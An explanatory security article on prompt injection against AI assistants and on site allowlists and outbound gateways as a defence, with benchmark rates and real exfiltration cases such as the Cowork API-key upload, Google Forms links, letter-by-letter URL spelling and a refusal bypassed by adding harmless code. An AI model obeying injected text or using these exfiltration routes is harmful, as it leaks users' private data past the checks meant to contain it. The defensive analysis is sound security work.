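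| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injections by GPT-Red | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | 0.05% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Unclear | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Unclear | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Unclear | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5, browser extension | 100 per environment | Yes | Off | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5, browser extension | 100 per environment | Yes | On | 1.4% |

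Only rates from the same test are comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has one of the lowest rates in the table, 0.05 per cent, and a fairly high one, 20 per cent. The lower rate is for direct injections, which the attacker writes into the model's own input, and OpenAI had trained the model against that same attacker. The higher rate is from an outside firm's test, with 15 attempts, of indirect injections, such as those in web pages or emails.

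The browser result of zero is impressive but doesn't prove immunity. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The result also depends on the safeguards. Without them, Opus 5 did worse than the smaller Sonnet 5, which had a rate of 0.93 per cent.

Added safeguards also vary in effectiveness. With Opus 4.5, the browser extension's original safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4 per cent.

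Results from one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that attacks on the graphical interface often worked. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher used a web page to make Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, run an attacker's code up to 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. The security company PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in such findings, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider in simulated office work.

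### Attackers who adapt

*AutoPI* (2026) points out that most benchmarks come with fixed attacks, which are injections the researchers wrote beforehand. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works or rewrites an injection after seeing how the assistant responds to it. A defence can therefore score well on these benchmarks and still fail against an adaptive attacker.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The title refers to the attacker's advantage of being able to look for weaknesses after the defender has committed to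 a design.

Researchers have since built language models that specialise in writing injections. One of these, *PISmith* (2026), attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections. It succeeded 87 per cent of the time on the first try and every time within ten tries. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was harder to attack, with success rates of 24 and 38 per cent, but training PISmith on more varied tasks improved its attacks.

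Such attackers could also be useful for defence, since each successful injection is a training example. In November 2026, He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm published evidence that collecting more examples isn't enough. They ran PISmith and an older attacker, RL-Hammer, against the same small Qwen model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, compared with 33 per cent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

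The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both with three methods they hadn't used in training. Two of these were adaptive, with about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful method hijacked for this model and a Llama model.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
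|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama, supervised training | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen, supervised training | 6 | 5 |

In three of the four cases, the model trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. Both models in each comparison had been trained, so the results don't show that training made them weaker than they were before. The first difference is large, but the other three are only one or two tasks each. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the hijacking rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

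Their explanation is that the automated attackers repeat themselves. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick in different words. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer satisfied its variety measure by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such copies may learn to resist only a few tricks.

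He and colleagues therefore built an attacker that earns an extra reward for succeeding with a technique it hasn't used before. A language model sorts the attacks by technique, though the researchers haven't checked its sorting against human judgement. Training on the resulting collection, with more precise feedback on each step, cut the success rate of fixed attacks to under half a per cent. Adaptive attackers still hijacked up to 10 per cent of the same 40 tasks. Their attacks were written by a small model, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often.

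### A low rate over many pages

If each hostile page independently has probability p of hijacking an assistant, the chance that at least one of n pages succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all fail. With p at 0.5 per cent and 200 hostile pages, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent. Lowering p to 0.05 per cent reduces it to about 10 per cent.

Here n counts only hostile pages. If one page in a thousand were hostile, an assistant that opened 500 pages a day would take more than a year to encounter 200 hostile ones. Nobody knows the true proportion, and it probably differs greatly between, say, a bank's website and the comments under a popular post.

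Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula overstates the danger if some situations are much more vulnerable than others. In the extreme case, 0.5 per cent of users have a set-up that every attack defeats, and everyone else is completely safe. The average success rate is still 0.5 per cent, and a randomly chosen user's risk remains 0.5 per cent even after 200 hostile pages. Published results show a milder version of this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers in Gray Swan's test succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred.

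The formula understates the danger if one attempt helps the next. An attacker may learn from failures, and a successful injection may plant false information in the assistant's memory. Injections can also spread. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found injections that made agents copy them into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw this only in simulations, but in real use, one hijacked assistant could expose its user's contacts to many more attacks. The value of p may also be too low if it comes from a test with fixed attacks.

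### Whether the problem has a complete solution

In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved and compared it with scams and social engineering, The Decoder reports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion that month, reasoning that language models, unlike databases, can't keep commands and data apart. It advised developers to limit what a hijacked system can do.

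Success rates have fallen since then, so attacks on a particular person take more attempts. An attacker needs 20 attempts on average at a constant success rate of 5 per cent, and 200 at 0.5 per cent. Each attempt may require a new email, which takes work and may attract attention. Lower rates are less of an obstacle to attacks through public web pages. If 10,000 assistants visit a hostile page that works 0.5 per cent of the time, about 50 are hijacked, and the attacker has written only one page. The attacker can also subscribe to the assistant and test wordings in private before publishing any.

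PYMNTS describes even a 1 per cent attack success rate in Anthropic's browser tests as a meaningful risk. Kim and colleagues argue that developers can't secure an assistant by protecting individual components alone. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents, the model's behaviour is not a security control. The documentation advises customers to restrict network access to the destinations an agent needs and to review those permissions regularly.

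## How a site allowlist works and what it prevents

Training and filters are meant to stop the model from obeying an attacker. If they fail, an allowlist can still help by blocking the connection the attacker needs. In the electricity-tariff task, the user might permit the current supplier, one other supplier and a well-known comparison site. The assistant could not then open any other site, whether the user's request or a stranger's comment pointed to it.

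### The reading effect and the sending effect

An allowlist reduces the number of strangers who can put text in front of the model. The criminal's comparison site isn't on the list, so the assistant never loads the hidden request for twelve bills. The list also limits where a hijacked assistant can send data. If the same request arrives by email, the model may try to submit the bills to the criminal's server, but the connection fails because that server isn't on the list.

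Both effects are incomplete because strangers can still send email to the mailbox or post on permitted sites, and some permitted sites can pass data to an attacker.

Developers can strengthen protection against data leaks without strengthening protection against injected instructions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally takes search results from an index that OpenAI maintains, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Because the agent doesn't contact the site, the site's owner receives nothing. The stored text may still contain an injected instruction, so OpenAI advises users to treat search results as untrusted.

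Limiting the types of request an agent can send does not fully prevent data leaks. A browser uses the GET method to ask for a page and usually the POST method to submit a form. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that restricts Codex in the cloud to GET and two similar methods. This blocks most form submissions, but a GET request can still carry private data in the web address.

Google designed Chrome's assistant to treat reading and sending separately. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each task. The assistant may read pages from "read-only" origins, and may also click and type on "read-writable" ones. If a frame comes from any other origin, the browser withholds its contents from the model. For the tariff task, the mailbox could be read-only and the comparison site read-writable. The assistant could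 then copy the household's consumption into the form but couldn't write an email. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, since a made-up address could contain stolen data. The first version tracked only the read-writable set.

### Why the check sits outside the model

An allowlist that exists only in the model's instructions depends on the model to follow it. An internal test at Anthropic in February 2026 illustrates the weakness of relying on the model. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step asked Claude to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

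As in SearchLeak and CometJacking, the instruction arrived as the user's own request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or access to the credentials file.

The program that runs the model's tool calls can inspect a command before running it, but the command may start another program whose connections it can't inspect. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the team that attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, warns that attackers often reach a restricted tool through a permitted one. It therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limits on every process in the sandbox. It also recommends preventing the assistant from editing its own configuration files, because a hijacked assistant could otherwise weaken its restrictions.

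An outbound gateway is a program that checks all of the assistant's outgoing traffic and can block it. The assistant has no control over this program. The gateway's developers can assume that the model will sometimes try to contact an attacker. GitHub Next's *Security Architecture*, which documents a firewall for coding agents, states this assumption openly and explains that the firewall makes such attempts fail rather than preventing them.

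### Browser, proxy, DNS and firewall

Developers can enforce a list in four places. One is a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs.

| Place | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Full addresses, frames, clicks and typing | Connections made by other programs, such as a shell command |
| Proxy | Host names, and full requests if it decrypts them | Programs that don't use the proxy, and sites hidden inside an encrypted connection |
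| DNS server | Names that a program looks up | Connections to a numerical address, and what happens on a permitted site |
| Firewall | Numerical addresses and ports of all connections | Differences between sites that share an address, and what happens on a permitted site |

Much of the proxy's weakness comes from encryption. When a program opens an HTTPS page through an ordinary proxy, it gives the proxy the host name and encrypts everything else, so the proxy can't read the path or the contents. The proxy may also be unable to identify the real destination, because many sites share the servers of a large hosting network. In domain fronting, a program requests a permitted site on such a network through the proxy, then names a different site inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* and Docker, which makes container software, both warn about this technique.

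A proxy can check the contents of encrypted requests by decrypting each one, inspecting it and encrypting it again. The operator must first install the proxy's certificate on the assistant's machine so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real site. The proxy can then read everything that passes through it, including passwords, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

Some programs also ignore the proxy setting and connect directly. A firewall can prevent this by dropping all outgoing traffic except traffic to the proxy. CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes such a set-up, in which the assistant has "no second path" to the internet.

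Anthropic's example of a secure container goes further. The container has no network connection and can communicate only with a proxy outside it. DNS lookups from inside the container also fail, which blocks the leak through domain names described earlier. A virtual machine can be isolated in an equivalent way if it has no external network interface and connects to the proxy through a virtual socket.

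NVIDIA's team recommends limiting DNS lookups to trusted servers. This blocks leaks through DNS only if those servers also refuse to look up names that aren't on the allowlist.

### How the gateway decides

A careful gateway checks each request in this order:

1. **Parse and normalise the address.** The gateway separates the host from the port, path and query. It converts the host to lower case and foreign letters to their standard form. In `www.wattcompare.example@collect.example`, everything before the @ sign is a user name, and the real host is `collect.example`. The gateway must follow the same parsing rules as the program that makes the connection, or the two may identify different hosts.

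2. **Match the host.** In OpenAI's rules for Codex, an exact entry matches only itself. The entry `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com`, while `**.example.com` matches both. A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it. In GitHub's agentic workflows, by contrast, a plain domain entry includes all its subdomains, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*. The same line can therefore permit more sites in one product than in another.

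3. **Check the numerical address.** The gateway looks up the host only after the name has matched, because the lookup itself can leak data. It then refuses addresses on the machine itself or on a private network. On many cloud machines, such an address leads to an internal service that hands out access credentials. Codex refuses private addresses even if the name is on its list.

4. **Check the method and path, if the policy has them.** NVIDIA's *Network Policies* documents rules of this kind for OpenClaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandbox for such assistants. OpenClaw may only read from its documentation site, for example, and only the OpenClaw program itself may contact the npm package registry. For HTTPS sites, the gateway has to decrypt the request to check these details.

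5. **Repeat the procedure for every redirect.** Approval of the original address doesn't carry over to the next one.

6. **Refuse everything else.** This includes failed lookups and every host without a matching rule. An empty list should permit nothing, as it does in Codex.

DNS rebinding can bypass the address check. The attacker's DNS server first returns a public address, which passes the check, and then a private one when the program connects. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. Complete protection requires the connection to use the same numerical address that the gateway checked.

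### Five requests from the tariff task

Suppose the user's list contains three exact hosts. The assistant may read pages at `www.brightvolt.example`, the current supplier, and `www.fenpower.example`, a rival supplier. It may also read `www.wattcompare.example`, a comparison site, and submit forms there, but only to the path `/quote`. The gateway decrypts requests, so it can check methods and paths.

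| Request | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the postcode and consumption to `WWW.WattCompare.example/quote` | The host matches in lower case, and the method and path match | Allowed |
| Submit twelve bills to `www.wattcompare.example.quotes.example/quote` | The host belongs to the owner of `quotes.example` | Refused |
| Open a BrightVolt link that redirects to `collect.example` | The first address matches, but the second doesn't | First request allowed, redirect refused |
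| Open `www.fenpower.example` after someone has changed its DNS record to 192.168.1.1 | The name matches, but the address is private | Refused |
| Open `www.newgrid.example`, an honest supplier | No rule matches | Refused |

The second request would pass a badly written check that looked only for the permitted name anywhere in the address. In the third request, any stolen data in the link reaches BrightVolt's server but not the criminal's. BrightVolt may keep the data in its logs, which is a smaller problem.

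The last request shows a drawback of the list. If NewGrid sells the tariff at 25 pence per kilowatt-hour and the comparison site doesn't include it, the user misses the £72 saving. The list's protection is also limited, since the gateway would still allow the first request if the assistant pasted all twelve bills into the form, unless another rule inspected the contents.

### Silent Egress

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared an allowlist with defences in the prompt against the same attack. The researchers, who work at eBay, tested an assistant based on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model they ran on their own machine. They put secret data, such as an access key, in the text the model received. The user always asked for a summary of a page.

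The assistant program fetched the page automatically and added its title, description and text to the model's input. Hostile pages contained an instruction, presented as a routine security check, to put the secret in a web address on the attacker's server and open that address. The researchers recorded the requests that reached the server, so they didn't have to infer a leak from the assistant's reply.

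The instruction was in the page's title, description, body or link text. It asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces, and the assistant reached the page either directly or through redirects. Each of the 16 combinations had 30 runs, making 480 in total. A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of them, or 88.1 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives about 0.89. No request reached the server in 120 runs with harmless pages.

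In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the reply to the user looked harmless, so a safety check of the reply alone would have missed the leak.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. Requests reached the server in 99 per cent of runs when the model had to send the secret whole, and in 77 per cent when it had to send it in pieces. A run counted as soon as one request arrived, so the 77 per cent may include runs in which the server received only part of the secret.

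However, splitting made the leak harder to recognise. Sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7 per cent of runs with a whole secret and in 26.3 per cent with a split one. Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting gets past filters that inspect one request at a time. This is plausible, since four letters of a key look like ordinary data, but they tested their filters only against whole secrets. One of their figures for split secrets must also be wrong, because they report a leak rate of 15.8 per cent over the first three requests, which can't be lower than the 26.3 per cent for the first request alone.

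The researchers then tested each defence in 30 runs, with the instruction in the body of the page and the secret sent whole.

| Defence | Assistant attempted the leak | Data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Security rules in the prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Rules and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist | 100% | 0% |
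| Blocking suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The hardened prompt, which contained a rule never to follow instructions from web content, cut the leak probability from 1.000 to 0.667. With the allowlist, the model attempted the leak every time but never succeeded, so the protection didn't depend on any improvement in the model's behaviour. The list contained four domains, and the attacker's domain, `evil-collector.net`, wasn't one of them. Any correctly working list would have blocked it, so the result doesn't show how the list would perform against an attacker who found a route through a permitted site.

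The other zeros are weaker evidence. The address check refused paths containing words such as "collect" and "steal", so an attacker could try a less suspicious name. The results for the two content filters are puzzling because a filter on outgoing requests shouldn't change how often the model attempts one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings when the filter was active, but they don't explain how information about the filter could have reached the model.

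They deliberately made conditions easy for the attacker. The secret was already in the model's input, the prompt contained little besides the tool format, and they tested only one small model. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably. But attacks succeed much less often against recent large models, so 88 per cent is a poor estimate for current products. The study also left out leaks through DNS.

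### The case for strict lists

NVIDIA's team names three mandatory controls for agents that run code. The first limits outbound network traffic (egress), and the other two prevent the agent from writing outside its working folder and from changing configuration files. The team bases these recommendations on its experience, and its guide includes no measurements.

Besides data theft, the team worries about remote control. An injected instruction can start a program that connects to the attacker's server and waits for commands. Because the connection begins inside the machine, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic doesn't stop it, but an allowlist can. The team recommends narrow allowlists, with the user approving any other connection, and a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that employees can't override. It also expects narrow allowlists to reduce approval prompts, since known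 destinations no longer need approval.

Vardanyan (2025), the founder of FillApp, argues in *Building Browser Agents* that code should set a browser agent's limits. He bases this on a year of running the company's commercial agent. In his view, the model's own judgement, classifiers and approval prompts will all let some attacks through, and even a 1 per cent failure rate is too high for an agent with access to email and a bank account.

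Under his proposal, an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a sales database, could reach only Salesforce and the system holding the records. He would also replace the general assistant with several specialised ones. For example, a LinkedIn research agent would have no access to email, so a hostile profile couldn't make it reveal any. This separation removes access to private data, one of the conditions that together make theft possible, and the allowlist limits where the agent can send data.

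The paper reports that the agent completed 45 of 53 challenges in a browser benchmark, but it gives no results for attacks on its allowlist. Vardanyan claims that a list prevents data from reaching third-party servers whatever text an attacker injects, but this assumes that permitted sites can't pass the data on. His approach suits office work that uses the same few sites every day. Someone with more varied tasks, such as finding a cheaper tariff and booking a restaurant table, would need several agents or a much longer list.

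### Default settings in current products

Coding agents usually start with no network access or with access only to a list of sites for downloading software. The table summarises documentation from OpenAI, NVIDIA and GitHub Next, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, and an announcement by GitHub (2025) about its Copilot coding agent.

| Product | Default access | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
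| Codex on the user's computer | None for commands; web search uses stored results | Full access or a custom list |
| Codex in the cloud | Internet during set-up, none while the agent works | About 70 preset development domains, a custom list or full access |
| Claude Code sandbox on the user's computer | None until the user approves a domain | Custom list |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Package registries, GitHub and other development sites | None, a custom list or full access |
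| GitHub Copilot coding agent, July 2025 | GitHub's recommended list | Custom list or no firewall |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Basic infrastructure, including common package mirrors | None or a custom list |
| OpenClaw in NemoClaw | A few OpenClaw and NVIDIA services, package sites and the chosen search provider | Narrower or wider preset lists |

These settings can be less strict than they appear. If a Codex user turns on network access for commands but not the separate proxy feature, commands can reach any site. For its own staff, OpenAI uses a stricter policy that permits expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In Claude Code's cloud version, GitHub operations and connectors to other services use separate channels, so they can still work when the user sets network access to "None".

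NemoClaw prompts the user to approve each unlisted destination, and an approval lasts for the rest of the session. NVIDIA's own red team considers it inadequate for a single approval to cover many later connections.

Personal assistants more often check each request than rely on a short list of sites. In Chrome, a gating function chooses the origins for each task. OpenAI's Atlas browser uses Safe Url, which is designed to detect when an address would send information from the conversation to a third party. OpenAI says the assistant then asks the user or blocks the request.

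Meta's Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, on each user's virtual machine. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta as saying that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks outgoing data against existing policies that authorise its release. Sentinel is an outbound gateway in the sense used here, but its protection depends on how broad those policies are.

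## How data escapes through allowed sites

An allowlist checks which host a request goes to, but not who will receive the data there. Millions of customers share the hosts of a large online service, and an attacker can be one of them. If a hijacked assistant sends data to the attacker's account on a permitted service, the gateway will allow the connection because the host is on the list. This matters little on a small supplier's website, where the company itself receives whatever a visitor submits.

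### The Claude Cowork leak

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's assistant for office work on a desktop computer. The user selects a folder, and Claude reads the files and writes code to process them. The code runs in a virtual machine that can reach only a short list of domains. Cowork needs `api.anthropic.com`, the address through which programs use Anthropic's models and file storage, so the list includes it.

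Other customers' programs use the same address. Each request contains an API key, a secret string that identifies a customer's account, and Anthropic stores any uploaded file in that account.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated such a leak in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. In the demonstration, the user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a "skill" for real-estate work, of the kind people find online. The skill was a Word document containing hidden instructions in white one-point type with almost no line spacing. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with this skill, Claude followed the instructions and ran a command that uploaded the largest available file to Anthropic, using the attacker's API key from the same document.

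Cowork never asked for approval. The attacker could then open the file in their own account and ask Claude questions about it. The file contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records after reading a malicious integration guide. The report gives no success rates, so it shows that data could escape this way but not how often an attack would work.

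Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had found the weakness before Cowork existed, in October 2025, in the environment where Claude's chat app runs code. The default network setting was "Package managers only", but the first entry on its list of allowed sites was Anthropic's own API. Rehberger's Embrace The Red report, *Claude Pirate*, describes an attack that saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it. The method could upload up to 30 megabytes at a time. Claude often refused, apparently because a readable API key among the instructions looked suspicious. Rehberger got around this by mixing in harmless code, such as a line that prints "Hello, world".

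Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later it reversed that decision, which it blamed on a problem in its process. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic still hadn't fixed the flaw when Cowork launched.

Anthropic had advised Cowork's users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* then reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. Anthropic had fixed the leak by the end of May, when Willison (2026) praised its public account of the case.

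The fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that machine, so it rejects requests made with an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

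Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". When it allowed access to its own API, it had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

### Public uploads, forms and wildcards

Developers often permit `registry.npmjs.org` so that a coding agent can download packages. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that anyone with a free account can also publish a package there. An injected instruction could make the agent publish private data in a package, which the attacker would then download. On GitHub, the agent could put the data in a public repository. An attacker can also store further instructions on GitHub for a hijacked agent to collect.

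Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* covers a cruder version of these hypothetical attacks, which PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025 against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The default allowlist for Antigravity's browser included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. The attack aimed to send the user's Amazon cloud credentials there.

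Data can also escape through forms hosted on a trusted domain. The email program Superhuman let its AI's replies load images from only a few domains, including `docs.google.com`. Google Forms also uses that host, and a form's owner can write a link that contains an answer and submits it when opened. If an assistant uses such a link as an image address, the browser opens it automatically.

In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, researchers sent a user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the AI wrote the contents of other emails into a link to the attacker's form. The form received the full text of several emails, and another of the AI's replies leaked parts of more than 40. The user never had to open the malicious message. PromptArmor reported the problem on a Friday in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features the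 following Monday and issued a first patch on Tuesday.

PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes an attack on OpenAI's Codex that used the same route, Google Forms. The researchers reported it in April 2026, more than three months after publishing the Superhuman case, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

Wildcards in an allowlist can also let an agent reach sites that an attacker controls. A developer whose agent needs one storage folder in Amazon's cloud might allow `*.amazonaws.com`. Any customer of Amazon's cloud can create storage under that domain, so the rule also allows `attacker.s3.amazonaws.com`.

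Rehberger exploited this kind of rule in ChatGPT, which treated Microsoft's `windows.net` as safe. He opened a storage account on that domain and had ChatGPT load an image from an address there that contained the user's recent conversation history. He could then read the history in his storage logs. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he had reported this and several similar gaps to OpenAI in October 2024 and had heard of no fix when he published.

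A permitted domain can also change hands. Willison describes a case from September 2025 in which Salesforce's policy still listed `*.my-salesforce-cms.com` after the domain had expired. Researchers registered it, and Salesforce's AI agent sent sales contacts' email addresses to their server.

### Injected text on allowed sites

Permitted sites can also supply the instruction that starts an attack. PromptArmor tested Superhuman Go, an assistant that reads the page in the user's browser and can search connected accounts. While viewing a reviews site, the user asked whether their email contained anything that would help answer the negative reviews. A prompt injection on the site made the assistant take revenue and cost figures from an email and put them in the address of a one-pixel image, which sent them to the attacker's own domain. A strict rule on outgoing requests would have blocked the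 request to that domain, but the injection would still have hijacked the assistant.

*HackedGPT* (2025), a report by the security company Tenable, describes an attack through blog comments. ChatGPT uses a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, to open web pages. SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories or conversation, so an attacker who hijacks it can steal little. But the researchers wrote a blog comment that made SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions. When the user sent the next message, ChatGPT read these instructions as part of its own conversation and followed them. A display fault hid them from the user. Keeping private data away from the model that reads the web therefore gave little protection, because that model's output went unchecked to the model that had the data.

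Documents that other people share with the user create the same problem. In 2023, an attacker could share a Google Doc containing an injection with a user of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Google permitted images only from `*.google.com`, but anyone can run a small program on `script.google.com`, which that rule allowed, and collect the data there, as Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* explains.

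Checking a site before allowing it gives limited assurance. A stranger can post a review containing a prompt injection the next day, and Tenable built pages that showed an injection only to SearchGPT, so a person checking the same address would have seen ordinary content.

### Assessing four domains for the tariff task

PromptArmor suggests several questions to ask before permitting a domain:

- Can customers get their own addresses there and monitor the traffic to them?
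- Could the assistant submit data with an attacker's API key?
- Could it submit data to a place that an attacker controls, such as a form?
- Does an untrusted party control the domain itself?

PromptArmor also warns about hosts that carry content from users.

The table applies these questions to the electricity-tariff task, using the invented companies BrightVolt and WattCompare from the earlier example. Suppose the household also keeps its meter readings in a Google spreadsheet and BrightVolt stores its bills in Amazon's cloud.

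| Domain | Who could receive data there | Text from strangers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `www.brightvolt.example` | BrightVolt, or another customer if the assistant signs in to that customer's account | None on the tariff pages | Allow reading |
| `www.wattcompare.example` | WattCompare, readers of its reviews, and anyone whose email address is in the quotation form | Customer reviews | Allow reading and the quotation form only |
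| `docs.google.com` | The owner of any Google Form | Any shared document | Refuse |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Any Amazon cloud customer | Any customer's files | Replace with BrightVolt's exact storage address |

Even a harmless-looking site like BrightVolt can leak data, because an attacker can open a customer account there. An injected instruction could then tell the assistant to log in with the attacker's user name and password and paste the bills into a message to customer service. The attacker would find a copy in the account's sent messages. The Cowork leak worked the same way, but with an API key instead of a password. If the assistant only needs public tariff pages, a rule that blocks form submissions to BrightVolt prevents this attack.

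WattCompare needs more care because the assistant has to submit something there. Permitting only the path `/quote` keeps the assistant from publishing the bills as a review. But if the form offers to email the quotation, the assistant could enter the attacker's address, and WattCompare would send the attacker any personal details the quotation contains. The gateway would therefore have to check the email address as well as the path.

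Allowing `docs.google.com` carries a large risk for a small benefit, since the user can copy the meter readings into the request in less than a minute. Amazon's domain is easier to deal with, because the assistant needs only one of the many addresses the wildcard covers.

### What each repair leaves open

Replacing a wildcard with exact hosts usually takes little effort. If a cloud provider gives each customer a separate host, exact entries exclude the hosts of all other customers. They don't help on `docs.google.com`, `github.com` or `api.anthropic.com`, where customers share one host. Someone also has to remove old entries so that expired domains don't stay on the list.

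A gateway that decrypts requests can filter them by path and method, which lets it allow some uses of a shared host and block others. For example, it can allow downloads from npm but block publishing. A rule that permitted all GET requests would not have stopped the Google Forms attacks, because opening the link was enough to submit the data. The Cowork upload would also have been hard to block this way if the product needed to upload files itself, because a legitimate upload would have the same path and method and differ only in the key.

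OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that strict lists of trusted sites cause frequent false alarms, which teach people to click through warnings. ChatGPT instead opens a link automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found that exact address in public. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address that the model has just created with an account number in it shouldn't be in the crawler's index. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for a different site or warns the user.

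Attackers can get around such rules by having the assistant spell the data out. They prepare an address for each letter and digit in advance, and the assistant opens the addresses one after another, leaving the secret in the server's log. *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, describes this attack on a version of ChatGPT that could open the addresses it found but not change them. To keep the characters in order, the researchers supplied a separate address for each character in each position. An 11-digit account number would need 110 addresses, one for each of the 10 digits in each of the 11 positions. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in December 2025.

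The trick was used against Claude again in a case that Willison recorded in July 2026. A hostile site claimed that AI visitors had to identify their users by following alphabetical links, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude's page-reading tool from following links it found in pages it had fetched. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that using one address per letter can still get around OpenAI's newer check, and that OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper.

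In both the Radware and Claude cases, the letters went to the attacker's own site, which a strict allowlist would have blocked. Tenable found a way to send them through a permitted domain. Links in Bing's search results start at `bing.com`, which ChatGPT always accepted, and redirect to the listed site. The researchers got Bing to index a page for each letter and used the resulting links. The gateway described earlier, which checks each redirect, would stop this version at the second address.

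Binding requests to the user's own account addresses the cause of the Cowork leak. Embrace The Red proposed this in October 2025, and Anthropic's proxy works this way. Anthropic could issue a token and recognise it because it ran both the assistant and the service. A gateway for many outside services has to handle each one's method of identifying customers. A credential broker, which holds the user's real keys, can help. But if a Google Form accepts anonymous answers, the gateway has no account to check.

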